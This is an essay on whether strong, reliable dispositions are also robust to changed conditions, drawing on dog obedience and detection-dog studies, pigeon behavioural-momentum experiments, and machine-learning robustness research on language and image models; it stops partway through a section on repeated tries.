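### The student who passes only one tutor's tests

The same question arises when people infer from a language model's successes that it has some mental capacity. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine a common way of resisting this inference, which they call the Robustness Strategy. They imagine a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but performs at chance on tests from other instructors. The tutor had concluded that he understood arithmetic, but now she has to consider whether he cheated or memorised the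 answers to questions she had reused.

The strategy starts from the premise that a model with a certain capacity should perform well on every kind of task for which that capacity is enough. On this reasoning, if the model fails at one such task, we should become less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes elsewhere. Sceptics have argued this way about language models' grasp of people's mental states, because small changes to the wording of a test can make the models answer wrongly.

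Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures can count against a capacity, but only if no equally good explanation is consistent with having the capacity. The evidence against the student's having the capacity is strong because he scores at chance on everyone else's tests, and memorised answers explain both his successes and his failures. A single failure is seldom enough, but a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors could be strong evidence.

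Their best example of a harmless failure is language models' past trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives text as *tokens*, chunks that are often longer than a letter, so the word might arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". A model that miscounts may have no access to the individual letters, much as a batter with sand in his eyes can't see the ball.

People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark often answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. They know the story but respond to a familiar pattern. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy, saying "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave that answer when someone changed the riddle so that the mother died instead. Some people concluded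 that the models could only repeat what they had read. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that nobody draws that conclusion about people who fall for the Moses question.

This is a fair reply to someone who denies that the models can reason at all, but a much weaker defence if the question is how wide a range of cases they can reason about. A habit of answering from a familiar pattern still limits reliability, in people as well as in models, and anyone who relies on the answers needs to know when they come from that habit.

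If a model has seen a puzzle in training, changing the characters' names may not make the puzzle new, so success on the altered version is weak evidence of the capacity being tested. There is no agreed measure of how much has to change. It is also unclear which features belong to a capacity. For example, people tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. A theory that makes this discomfort part of belief implies that a system without it has no beliefs, while a very permissive theory implies that even a chess computer has them. Researchers therefore have to decide what the capacity is supposed to be sufficient for before they can take the first step of the strategy.

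### Failing and not trying

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that separates some of these cases. A model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing each word of the answer. "Trying" means only that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task.

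They illustrate the definition with Kevin, who can tell Ming-dynasty vases from forgeries. He doesn't lose this ability in a badly lit room. But if he has only been separating worn vases from well-preserved ones, and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones, his perfect score doesn't show that he can detect forgeries.

Harding and Sharadin suggest finding out what a model is doing by editing its input. The answer should change only if the edit matters to the task, and should always change if it does. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly answers 57, but if it still answers 57 when the user changes 23 to 24, it was not adding. BERT, an early language model, is a real example. It scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, but researchers found that it relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting a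 conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

Under this test, small changes count against a capacity when they show that something else produced the successes. A prompt that merely makes a model perform badly is more like poor lighting, since the definition requires only one set of conditions in which the model does well. Harding and Sharadin exclude prompts that contain the answer, because a model that repeats such a prompt isn't trying to do the task.

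A capability in this sense therefore need not be robust. Dog A would count as able to sit on command even if it did so in only one of the ten settings. Like Storrs-Fox's account of fallibility, the definition also sets aside failures that often matter for obedience, here outputs in which the model didn't try. For people who want to know what a model will do in practice, Harding and Sharadin recommend separately measuring how often it tries.

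On their account, a filter that stops every harmful output masks a language model's general ability to produce such outputs, but the model and filter together lack that ability.

### Telling the two apart

The natural test is to take away the suspected obstacle and see whether the behaviour returns. Taking the dog home is no use, because it would sit there at once on either reading. The owner has to remove the squirrel and leave the dog in the park. It is just as informative to bring the squirrel, or something equally distracting, into the house. These invented figures for two new dogs show why both are worth trying:

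| Setting | Dog E sits | Dog F sits |
|---|---|---|
| Home, no squirrel | 98% | 98% |
| Home, squirrel | 12% | 95% |
| Park, no squirrel | 96% | 14% |
| Park, squirrel | 10% | 10% |

An owner who compared only a quiet home with a park full of squirrels would find the dogs identical. The other two rows show that squirrels stop dog E in both places, and that its disposition extends to the park. Squirrels make almost no difference to dog F, so either its disposition doesn't extend to the park or something else there is the obstacle, such as unfamiliar smells. This makes absence harder to establish than blockage, although absence becomes more likely each time the owner removes a possible obstacle and the dog still fails.

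The behaviour should also return at once. If dog F starts to sit in the park after 200 practice commands, the practice may have created a disposition that wasn't there before. Success after a few reminders is harder to interpret. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a model's success after a little further training is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. Some things are quick to learn, though, so a comparison makes the evidence better. If a dog that has never had a lesson learns to sit in the park after just as few commands, dog F's earlier training doesn't explain its quick success.

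When an obstacle varies in strength, its effect should usually vary too. Dog E might nearly always sit when a squirrel is 50 metres away, about half the time at 20 metres and hardly ever at 5. That pattern supports the first reading only if the rest of the scene stays the same. If the owner instead walks from the kitchen to the garden to the park, obedience could decline just as gradually because each new place is less like the one where the dog learned the command.

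The same method works for the miscounted letters. A researcher could put spaces between the letters of "strawberry" so that the model receives them separately. If it then counts correctly without further training, the tokens were probably the obstacle. If it still miscounts, the tokens are a much weaker excuse.

Knowing a disposition's causal basis can help settle whether it is blocked or absent when behaviour alone cannot. *On Two Recent Defenses* reports that Alexander Bird defines an antidote as something that breaks the causal chain leading to the response. If a disposition is blocked in this way, there should be a chain to break. Engineers know roughly how a blow cracks glass and how packing absorbs the shock. Trainers know far less about what happens inside a dog, but a dog that starts to sit on command and then bolts after a squirrel gives more evidence of a blocked disposition than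 one that never reacts to the command. With a language model, researchers can also examine the internal processes. Harding and Sharadin expect that some questions about what a model is trying to do will require interventions on its internal representations, since different processes can produce the same behaviour.

Even complete evidence would not settle which description to use. Someone who knew everything about dog E could say either that squirrels mask its disposition to sit or that it is disposed to sit when there are no squirrels, and Lewis's remark about book-keeping seems right here. Both descriptions leave the 10% on the response curve, and an owner who lets the dog off the lead beside a road should expect squirrels.

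## Whether reliable responses are also wide-ranging in trained animals

In experiments on dogs and pigeons, the strength and robustness of a disposition often increase together, but not always. People usually expect a dog that hardly ever fails to sit on command in the kitchen to do so in the park too, but an animal can be nearly perfect in training and fail after a small change. Extra food can also make a behaviour less frequent but harder to disrupt.

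### A known command and a new one

In *Factors affecting response of dogs to obedience instruction*, Braem and Mills filmed 56 handlers telling their dogs to sit during ordinary weekly classes at four training schools. Every dog already knew the command, but only 38 of them (68%) obeyed the first time. Dogs were less likely to obey if they weren't looking at the handler, or if the handler said something else first, such as the dog's name. Only 61% of handlers gave the spoken command they had told the researchers they used. These results don't show what caused the failures, since people may talk more to dogs that tend not to listen.

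Braem and Mills therefore ran an experiment with 12 other dogs. Each dog had a command it already knew, "down" for ten of them, and learned a new one, "uff", which meant jumping onto a low platform. The same trainer gave every command with her hands behind her back and her eyes straight ahead. Before each test, a dog had to respond correctly to the known command at least five times out of six and to the new one at least four times out of six.

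The trainer then preceded the command with the dog's name, the name and a two-second pause, or the German word "Banane", which meant nothing to the dogs. Later she repeated the test in a second room, similar in size but with more furniture, where she also gave the commands on their own. The first table compares each condition with the plain command in the training room. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05.

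| What came before the command | Known command, training room | Known command, second room | "Uff", training room | "Uff", second room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (baseline) | no significant drop | (baseline) | drop, *p* = 0.013 |
| Name | no significant drop | no significant drop | no significant drop | drop, *p* = 0.013 |
| Name and pause | no significant drop | drop, *p* = 0.043 | drop, *p* = 0.043 | drop, *p* = 0.008 |
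| "Banane" | drop, *p* = 0.014 | drop, *p* = 0.036 | drop, *p* = 0.014 | drop, *p* = 0.008 |

The second table shows the effect of the move alone, by comparing the same words in the two rooms.

| What came before the command | Known command | "Uff" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no significant drop | drop, *p* = 0.013 |
| Name | no significant drop | drop, *p* = 0.028 |
| Name and pause | no significant drop | drop, *p* = 0.022 |
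| "Banane" | no significant drop | drop, *p* = 0.011 |

The better-established command thus seems to have been more robust, but the two commands differed in several ways. The known command had a longer history and had to meet a stricter criterion. Owners had probably also used it in many places, whereas the dogs had heard "uff" in only one room. This more varied practice could explain the result even if strength made no difference.

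The criterion is also a poor measure of how strong each disposition was. A dog that obeys two-thirds of the time on average has about a 35% chance of obeying at least five times out of six.

Even if the known command was stronger, it may have been just as sensitive to the change of room. Suppose the move divides the odds of obeying by four. A dog that obeys 98% of the time has odds of 49 to 1, which fall to about 12 to 1, or 92%. A dog that obeys 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to even, or 50%. A study of 12 dogs could easily miss the first drop but would probably detect the second. If the required level is 90%, the stronger disposition is still more robust, because it starts far enough above that level to stay above it after the move.

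### Distance, voice and the generalization gradient

Small changes in the trainer can matter as much as a change of room. Fukuzawa, Uetake and Tanaka (2010), in *Effect of changing human visible information on obedience in dogs (Canis familiaris)*, taught seven dogs to sit and to come. The trainer began 70 cm from the dog and moved further back each time the dog reached 85% correct. In the first series of training, the dogs made significantly more mistakes with "sit" at 140 cm than at 70 cm, so they became less reliable when the trainer was just one step further away. "Come" was less affected, perhaps because a dog that comes ends up close to the trainer.

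Earlier work by Fukuzawa, Mills and Cooper, which Braem and Mills summarise, found that obedience could decline when the handler changed posture or distance, moved out of view or wore sunglasses. In a companion experiment, *The effect of human command phonetic characteristics on auditory cognition in dogs* (2005), they trained six dogs to obey tape-recorded commands reliably. When they then altered the speech sounds, performance fell markedly in every case.

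The sunglasses are better evidence of low robustness than the altered sounds, because they are clearly not part of the command. A dog that ignores a mispronounced "sit" may just be good at telling words apart, and whether that is a failure depends on which sounds count as the command.

Dogs don't always depend on such cues. Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024), in *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?*, studied dogs whose owners had taught them words with buttons that play recordings. The dogs responded appropriately to the words even without their owners' body language.

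Psychologists use a *generalization gradient* to measure how a response falls off as the stimulus changes from the one used in training. In 1956, Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish trained pigeons to peck a key lit in one colour by occasionally rewarding them with food. They then stopped the food and showed the birds a range of colours. The birds pecked most at or near the original colour, and less as the colours grew more different from it. A gradient is a response curve in which only one circumstance varies, here the wavelength of the light. Its height at the original colour corresponds to strength, and its width at a chosen height corresponds to robustness.

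Suppose that a bird has a 60% chance of pecking at the original colour, and that this chance falls by 5 percentage points for every 10 nanometres of difference in wavelength. The chance stays above 50% for differences of less than 20 nanometres. If training raises the chance by 20 points at every wavelength, it stays above 50% for differences of less than 60 nanometres, so the response is both stronger and more robust. But training could also make the chance fall faster as the colour changes. If it starts at 80% and falls by 20 points for every 10 nanometres, it stays above 50% only for differences of less than 15 nanometres. The response is then stronger than before training but less robust. Training could have this effect by rewarding pecks at the original colour and never rewarding pecks at similar colours.

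A gradient can also keep its shape when a behaviour stops and later returns. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* describes an experiment by Diaz and colleagues in which rats learned to press the middle of seven levers. They also pressed the other levers, but less often the further a lever was from the middle. The researchers then stopped rewarding lever presses and rewarded the rats for pulling a chain instead. When the researchers stopped rewarding chain pulls too, the rats briefly went back to the levers and spread their presses in much the same way as before.

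### Sniffer dogs

Detection dogs provide the clearest examples of high strength with a narrow range. In *An Evaluation of Detection Dog Generalization*, all seven dogs found a 30-gram training sample of an explosive, but five missed a 13-kilogram sample of an unfamiliar explosive in the same setting. Because the dogs found the small sample there, the misses can't be explained by the researchers' earlier suspicion that dogs didn't expect to find explosives where they worked. When the researchers presented only 30 grams of the unfamiliar explosive, five of the seven dogs found it on the first trial. The quantity seems to have been a large part of the problem, although the dogs still did worse than with their training sample.

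Other changes to the target can have similar effects. Lazarowski and Dorman, whose work appears in the review *Canine Olfaction*, trained dogs to detect potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. When tested on four explosive mixtures containing it, 87% of the dogs missed at least one. Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*, found that explosives dogs were poor at detecting C4 and TNT in taped boxes before they were trained for that task.

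New places can be less of a problem for experienced dogs than new forms of a target. Gazit, Goldblatt and Terkel (2005), in *The role of context specificity in learning*, worked with seven highly trained explosives dogs in four experiments:

1. The dogs alternated between path A, which always had five hidden explosives, and path B, a very similar path that never had any. Within a few sessions they searched less on path B but not on path A.
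2. The dogs then worked only on path B, where the researchers hid one explosive every fourth day. The dogs were significantly less likely to find it than they had been to find explosives in the first experiment.
3. On a new but very similar path C, with an explosive equally rarely, the dogs searched harder and found more than on path B.
4. The researchers tried to restore searching on path B by hiding one explosive there every day for 12 days. The dogs did not return to their normal motivation.

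The dogs' searching was robust enough to extend to an unfamiliar path. Path B was harmless, and only the dogs' experience of finding nothing there created a gap in this range, which was local and hard to repair. The failure concerns persistence as well as robustness, because searching didn't survive the loss of its reward on path B, although it survived elsewhere.

### Behavioural momentum

Laboratory researchers can control rewards much more closely than dog trainers can. Nevin and Grace's *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* (2000) compares behaviour to a moving object, with response rate as its velocity and resistance to change as its mass. A lorry and a bicycle may travel at the same speed, but a gust of wind slows the bicycle more. Nevin's *An integrative model for the study of behavioral momentum* treats momentum as the product of the two, velocity and mass, as in physics.

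In an early experiment, Nevin let hungry pigeons peck for food under two alternating signals. Pecking earned food at unpredictable times, on average 60 times an hour under one signal and 20 times an hour under the other. He then gave the birds free food in the breaks between signals. They pecked less under both signals, but the proportional drop was smaller under the signal with more frequent food.

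Nevin and Grace plot the logarithm of the proportion of pecking that remains against the size of the disruption. The result is roughly a straight line, so

log(B / B₀) = −x / m,

where B₀ is the rate of pecking before the disruption, B is the rate during it, x is the size of the disruption and m is the resistance to change. The lines for the two signals had slopes of about −0.10 and −0.15. If a disruption cuts pecking to 50% under the richer signal, it should therefore cut pecking under the other to 0.5^1.5, or about 35%.

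Across many such experiments, resistance grows more slowly than the rate of reward:

m₁ / m₂ = (r₁ / r₂)^b,

where r₁ and r₂ are the rates of reward under the two signals and b is about 0.35. Tripling the rewards should multiply resistance by 3^0.35, or about 1.5, which is roughly what the two slopes show. Baseline pecking was also somewhat faster under the richer signal. So in this experiment, strength and robustness rose together. (A pecking rate isn't quite a probability, but a bird that pecks faster is more likely to peck in any given half-second.)

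In *Alternative reinforcement increases resistance to change*, Nevin, Tota and colleagues (1990) found that more frequent pecking in birds could also be easier to disrupt. In the first of two experiments, pecking earned food equally often under two signals, but under one of them extra food also arrived regardless of what the bird did. The birds pecked less under that signal. But when the researchers fed them before a session or stopped the food altogether, pecking fell faster and ended up lower under the signal without extra food.

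In the second experiment the extra food came from pecking a different key. The birds had a right-hand key and a left-hand key, and three signals told them what each would earn:

| Signal | Food per hour, right key | Food per hour, left key | Right-key pecking before disruption | Resistance of right-key pecking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 45 | slowest | high |
| B | 15 | 0 | intermediate | low |
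| C | 60 | 0 | fastest | high |

Resistance followed the total amount of food, which was 60 an hour under signals A and C and only 15 under B. The rate of pecking depended on how much of the available reward came from the right key. According to a formula by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein,

B = kr / (r + r₀),

where B is the rate of the response, r is the reward it earns, r₀ is reward from everything else and k is the most the animal could do. If k is 100 pecks a minute and the cage offers the equivalent of 5 other rewards an hour, the formula gives about 23 pecks a minute under signal A, 75 under B and 92 under C. These values of k and the other rewards are invented, but they produce the same order as the pigeons did.

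Measuring resistance as a proportion of the baseline can mislead. If one bird's pecking falls from 100 a minute to 60 and another's falls from 50 to 40, the second bird keeps a larger share (80% against 60%), but the first still pecks more. If the required level is 50 pecks a minute, only the first bird meets it. The first 1990 experiment avoids this objection because the pecking that was faster at baseline ended up slower in absolute terms as well as proportionally.

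The pattern appears in people as well as pigeons. Nevin and Grace report that Mace and colleagues found it in adults with intellectual disabilities who were sorting objects while a television was on, and that Cohen found it in students who were typing with a puzzle book within reach.

A stronger response can also be less robust even without extra food. In *Variable-ratio versus variable-interval schedules*, Nevin, Holland and McLean compared two ways for pigeons to earn food. Under one signal, food came after an unpredictable number of pecks. Under the other, it came for the first peck after an unpredictable time. The birds pecked faster when food depended on the number of pecks, even though they earned it equally often under both signals. But when disrupted, this faster pecking fell by a larger proportion of its baseline rate.

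### Equally accurate dogs

In *Pavlovian conditioning enhances resistance to disruption of dogs performing an odor discrimination*, Hall, Smith and Wynne (2015) come close to holding strength fixed while changing robustness. They taught 12 pet dogs to dig in whichever of two bins had a target smell. Each dog learned two pairs of smells, root beer against lemon and hazelnut against mint, and got a treat for every correct choice. In separate sessions, six of the dogs smelled one of their targets just before food dropped in front of them. These dogs were behind a gate or in a crate, so they could not practise digging. The other six smelled a target and got food at different times.

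The researchers included trials with no target in either bin to check that the dogs weren't reading the experimenter's movements, as the horse Clever Hans did. When the dogs chose a bin in these trials, they did no better than chance.

Before any disruption, the dogs in the first group were 96% accurate with the smell that had announced food and 94% accurate with their other target. The researchers then fed the dogs before sessions, hid food in both bins, and finally stopped giving treats. The first group kept on average 7 percentage points more of their baseline accuracy with the smell that had announced food than with the other target. The dogs that got the smell and the food separately showed no such advantage.

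This suggests that two equally strong responses can differ in robustness. However, the effect was small, and accuracies of 96% and 94% are so close to the maximum that the extra pairings could have made the response slightly stronger without the test detecting it. A better test would start with both responses at about 80% accuracy, where either could still improve.

### Disruption and the withdrawal of reward

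Nevin and Grace use "response strength" to mean resistance to change. They compare it to steel rods in concrete, which are hidden from view but make a difference under a heavy load. In the terms used so far, the rate of pecking is closer to strength, and resistance to change covers both robustness and persistence. A television, a smell of food or a big breakfast tests robustness, and stopping the reward tests persistence.

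The distinction is less clear in practice because stopping the reward also changes the circumstances. A pigeon that no longer gets food also stops hearing the feeder and seeing its light, and may peck less for that reason alone. Researchers call a drop in responding caused by such a change *generalization decrement*. *Resistance to extinction, generalization decrement, and conditioned reinforcement* (2008) describes an experiment in which the feeder and its light kept operating without food for some pigeons and were switched off for others. A difference between the two groups would show how much the missing sights and sounds matter.

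In the 1990 pigeon experiments, extra food made the trained response more resistant to feeding before the session and to the withdrawal of reward. The extra food seems to have increased both robustness and persistence, though the effect on persistence might have been smaller if the feeder had kept running.

### Intermittent reward

An animal rewarded only some of the time often keeps responding longer after the rewards stop than one rewarded every time. *Avian Emotions* calls this effect "ubiquitous" and notes that it occurs in many species. One explanation is that the animal finds the change harder to notice. A dog that gets a treat for one "sit" in five, at random, has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting no treats in a given run of ten commands. For a dog that gets a treat every time, a single missing treat is unusual. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* gives a similar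 explanation and cites a computer model that used the time since the last reward to estimate whether conditions had changed. The model also kept responding longer after intermittent reward.

Intermittent reward gives the trainer longer-lasting behaviour, but if this is right, it may do so only by delaying when the animal has evidence of a change, rather than by making the disposition better at surviving change.

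DeChant, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing odor detection performance after training with progressively leaner schedules*, applied the idea to detection dogs. Eighteen dogs learned to find the smell of smokeless powder at three openings in an automated apparatus. At first the smell was present in 90% of searches, and the dogs were about 98% accurate both in the training room and in a mirror-image room next door. Nine dogs then carried on with 90%, while the researchers gradually reduced the figure to 20% for the other nine. Finally, they tested all the dogs next door with the smell in only 10% of searches:

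| Group | Accuracy in the training room | Accuracy next door, targets in 10% of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Training with frequent targets | 97% | 60% |
| Training with increasingly rare targets | 93% | 91% |

These figures leave out one dog from the second group that stopped performing in both rooms. The training-room figures aren't a fair comparison, because the first group still had targets in 90% of its searches there and the second in only 20%. But the difference next door is large, and the room can't explain it, since all the dogs had done well there when targets were common.

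Most of the first group's loss came from not searching. These dogs failed to complete 35% of their searches in time, against 7% for the second group. When they put their noses to the opening with the target smell, they almost never missed it. They had become less disposed to look for the smell, though they were still as strongly disposed to respond to it as before.

The researchers found a similar but smaller effect in 23 working explosives dogs. After only three days of training, dogs that had practised with increasingly rare targets were 92% accurate when targets were rare or absent, compared with 82% for dogs that had practised with frequent ones. Many trainers may be missing this benefit. In an earlier survey of 38 professional handlers that DeChant and colleagues cite, three-quarters ran at most one search without a target per training session.

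In *Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies*, Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues discuss another remedy, planting known targets where dogs work. This can be difficult or dangerous with explosives. According to DeChant and colleagues, Porritt's team also had success with a harmless smell that the dogs had learned to report.

Toads are an exception to the usual finding that intermittent reward makes behaviour more persistent. *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* describes an experiment in which toads travelled along a runway to sit in a pool of water. Toads that found water every time kept going longer after the reward stopped than toads that found it only sometimes. The effect of intermittent reward on persistence therefore depends on how the animal learns.

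### Criticism of momentum theory

Behaviour that was rewarded intermittently can persist longer after rewards stop than behaviour that was rewarded every time. This is a problem for momentum theory, which predicts that more reward makes behaviour more persistent. Nevin and Grace explain it by including generalization decrement in their model. An animal that was always rewarded notices a bigger difference when the rewards stop, and this can outweigh its greater resistance to change. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that the total amount of reward can't predict persistence by itself.

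Researchers also dispute the explanation of the free-food experiments. Williams and Bell, whom Hall and colleagues cite, suggested that free food might arrive soon after a peck and so reward it by accident. Hall and colleagues avoided this by giving the extra food when their dogs could not dig. But Podlesnik and Fleet got a result that doesn't fit the theory. They gave pigeons free food under two signals and, in one case, changed the signal only while the free food was available, to weaken the link between the original signal and food. This should have lowered resistance under the original signal, but it didn't.

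The size of a reward affects resistance to change less consistently than its frequency does. Larger rewards have increased resistance in some pigeon experiments, but *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* describes others in which the effect seems to depend on the context. In a few pigeons, the size of the reward affected resistance even though it did not change the baseline rate of pecking.

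Simon, Bernardy and Cowie (2020), in *On the "Strength" of Behavior*, argue that the concept of response strength is superfluous and that treating strength as an unobservable cause of behaviour is harmful. De Haan and Simon point to a pigeon study that assessed "response strength" by both the steady rate of responding and resistance to change. By those measures, the free food in the 1990 experiment made pecking both weaker and stronger. The objection doesn't apply to strength defined as the probability of a response in stated circumstances, which researchers can observe.

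Clinicians who want to prevent harmful behaviour from returning after treatment can now also use Resurgence as Choice, a rival to momentum theory that treats relapse as a choice between options based on their past rewards. *On the Prospective Application of Behavioral Momentum Theory and Resurgence as Choice* presents both models as ways to make treatment last. The dispute between them and the problems with momentum theory concern why a slower response can be harder to disrupt, and don't undermine the finding itself.

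### Separating strength from robustness

Strength and robustness seem to rise together when extra practice also brings more variety or more reward, as it usually does when owners use a command for years. They do not rise together when training repeats one narrow version of a task, as with the 30-gram sample, or when food arrives independently of the behaviour. None of these experiments shows whether greater strength alone would increase robustness, because the experimenters changed something else at the same time or couldn't measure strength precisely enough.

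In a cleaner experiment, researchers would teach a new command to three groups of dogs. The *short* group would practise in one room until it obeyed about 80% of the time. The *long* group would practise in the same room until it reached about 95%. The *varied* group would hear the command as many times as the long group, but in five different rooms, including the one the other groups used. All three would earn treats for the same share of correct responses.

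The researchers would then test every dog in several rooms it had never seen. If the long group did better there than the short group, more practice in one place would have increased robustness as well as strength. They could also compare how far each group's odds of obeying fell, to see whether the long group was less sensitive to the change or only started with higher odds. If the varied group was less reliable than the long group in the first room but more reliable in the new ones, its disposition would be weaker but more robust, even though both groups had practised the same amount.

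Each dog would need to hear the command about 100 times in the first room, so that an estimated response rate near 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. In the new rooms, the researchers would have to give treats as before, so that the dogs don't learn that responses in new places go unrewarded. Each dog should hear only a few commands in each new room, so that the test itself gives it little practice. To measure persistence, the researchers could stop the treats in a later test in the first room.

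## Whether reliable performance carries over to new conditions in learned systems

Testing a machine-learning model normally doesn't change it, whereas a dog learns a little from every test. Researchers can therefore ask a language model the same question a thousand times, and they can also train a hundred copies to see how much the copies differ. Both methods make it easier than with dogs to find out whether a stronger disposition is also more robust.

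A model learns from *training data*, such as labelled photographs. Researchers then measure its accuracy on a *test set* of examples that they kept out of training but that usually come from the same source. Test accuracy measures strength, with the training conditions as the reference circumstances. To measure robustness, researchers test the model again under changed conditions, such as reworded questions or photographs from another country.

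Accuracy is an average over questions, so a model that scores 90% may have a 90% chance of getting each question right, or it may always get the same 90% right and miss the rest. Only testing the model repeatedly on the same questions can distinguish these cases.

Researchers disagree about how well a high score predicts performance in new conditions. Some think a model that has mastered a task will also be robust, but others have found models with nearly equal scores that perform very differently when conditions change.

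### Robustness as a result of mastery

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that once a question is easy for a model, it stays easy however it is phrased. They tested nine open-weight language models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The models averaged 97% accuracy on the easiest dataset, IMDB, where they judged whether film reviews were positive, and 45% on the hardest, GPQA, where they answered graduate-level questions.

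Each model answered 24 versions of every question. The versions combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions and two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. In the noise conditions, the researchers left the text unchanged, replaced the spaces with another character such as a tab, or put random characters at the beginning and end. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

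An extra 10 percentage points of accuracy went with about 10.5 more points of robustness, and accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On IMDB, all nine models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave matching answers on 81% to 94% of the questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately, because it will probably improve as models get better at each task.

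Part of this relationship comes from the measure itself. A model that gives the correct answer a high probability will usually repeat it, but a model that spreads probability across several options will rarely give the same answer 24 times. Matching answers would therefore become more common as accuracy rose, even if rewording a question had no more effect than repeating it. The temperature settings add to this problem because they allow answers to vary even when the wording stays the same. Comparing 24 versions of a question with 24 repeats of one version would show how much of the variation comes from wording and how much from noise.

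The paper compares the results with a random baseline, which assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every question. A model with a 97% chance would get all 24 versions of a question right only about 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). The models did much better than this, but questions differ in difficulty, so beating the baseline mainly shows that a model's mistakes cluster on particular questions.

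A model can also be consistent without being correct. On ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between scores and robustness. ToRR measures robustness by how little a model's score on each question varies between versions. On the financial questions in one of its datasets, the best of 14 models scored 47% and had a robustness of 59%. The worst, a small Llama model, scored 4% but had the highest robustness, 63%, because it failed nearly every time. Its output met only the first part of the formal definition in Kumar and Mishra's *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), which refers to output that stays "stable or correct".

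### A line between familiar and shifted data

Earlier evidence that robustness follows accuracy came largely from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues tested many models on familiar data and on shifted data, such as a newer collection of photographs. Models that did better on the familiar data usually did better on the shifted data, and when the two scores were plotted against each other on suitably rescaled axes, the points often lay close to a straight line.

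The models generally still lost accuracy, but their scores under familiar conditions predicted how much. Such a line appears if, for example, a shift divides every model's odds of being right by the same number, as with the dogs that changed rooms. The most accurate models are then the most likely to stay above a required level, so greater strength brings greater robustness. But since the shift affects every model's odds equally, the line doesn't show that mastering a task makes a model less sensitive to change.

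Later experiments found conditions in which the relationship reverses. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested models trained on coloured handwritten digits. The colour hinted at the digit, and some training labels were wrong. In the shifted test, the colour was a less useful hint and all the labels were right. Models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on shifted data when many were wrong.

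The same reversal appeared with a set of satellite images, but not when the researchers stopped training before the models had learned to reproduce all the wrong labels. The usual line therefore depends partly on the quality of the data and how closely a model fits it.

The coloured digits are an example of a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that helps in the training data but doesn't hold elsewhere. Kumar and Mishra consider such patterns one of the most significant causes of poor robustness. A language model might learn, for instance, that words like "no" and "never" usually mean that two sentences contradict each other. This shortcut raises the model's score on a test set from the same source, because the test set contains the same pattern. The model has a strong disposition to answer correctly, but only where the shortcut works.

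### Equal scores and unequal robustness

The clearest evidence that equally strong dispositions can differ in robustness comes from a 2020 paper, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only random details such as the order of the examples. All 100 copies scored about 84% on the standard test.

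The researchers then tested the copies on sentences where BERT's shortcut of relying on shared words would fail. For example, "the nurse thanked the pilot" doesn't imply "the pilot thanked the nurse", although both contain the same words. On examples that swapped subject and object like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, and their standard scores didn't predict which ones would do well.

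More recent results show that the problem can also occur in models with accuracy above 84%, which a defender of the mastery view could say is too low to count as mastery. One of these results comes from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b both scored about 94% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. The larger model gave 24 matching answers to 78% of the questions, and the smaller one to only 56%.

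Models with the same accuracy can differ in robustness, depending on how their mistakes are spread across questions. With 100 questions in 24 versions each, 94% accuracy means 144 wrong answers out of 2,400. If all the mistakes are on the same six questions, a model's answers match on every question, and its robustness is 100%. If every question has at least one mistake but none is always answered wrong, its robustness is zero. The larger model made mistakes on at most about 28 questions, and the smaller model on at least 44. Unlike the copies of BERT, these models differ in size, so their robustness may differ for predictable reasons.

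*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) similarly compares systems that detect fake news. Two had nearly the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% on their weakest topics. A third averaged 88.65%, with 97.37% on military stories and 75% on science. A response curve can therefore be uneven even across the topics of a single dataset. These results are weaker evidence about new conditions than the BERT experiment, in which the researchers changed the test specifically to defeat a shortcut.

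### Repeated tries and close variants

Current models can be very accurate on a single try but noticeably less dependable over many. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions come in families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in total.

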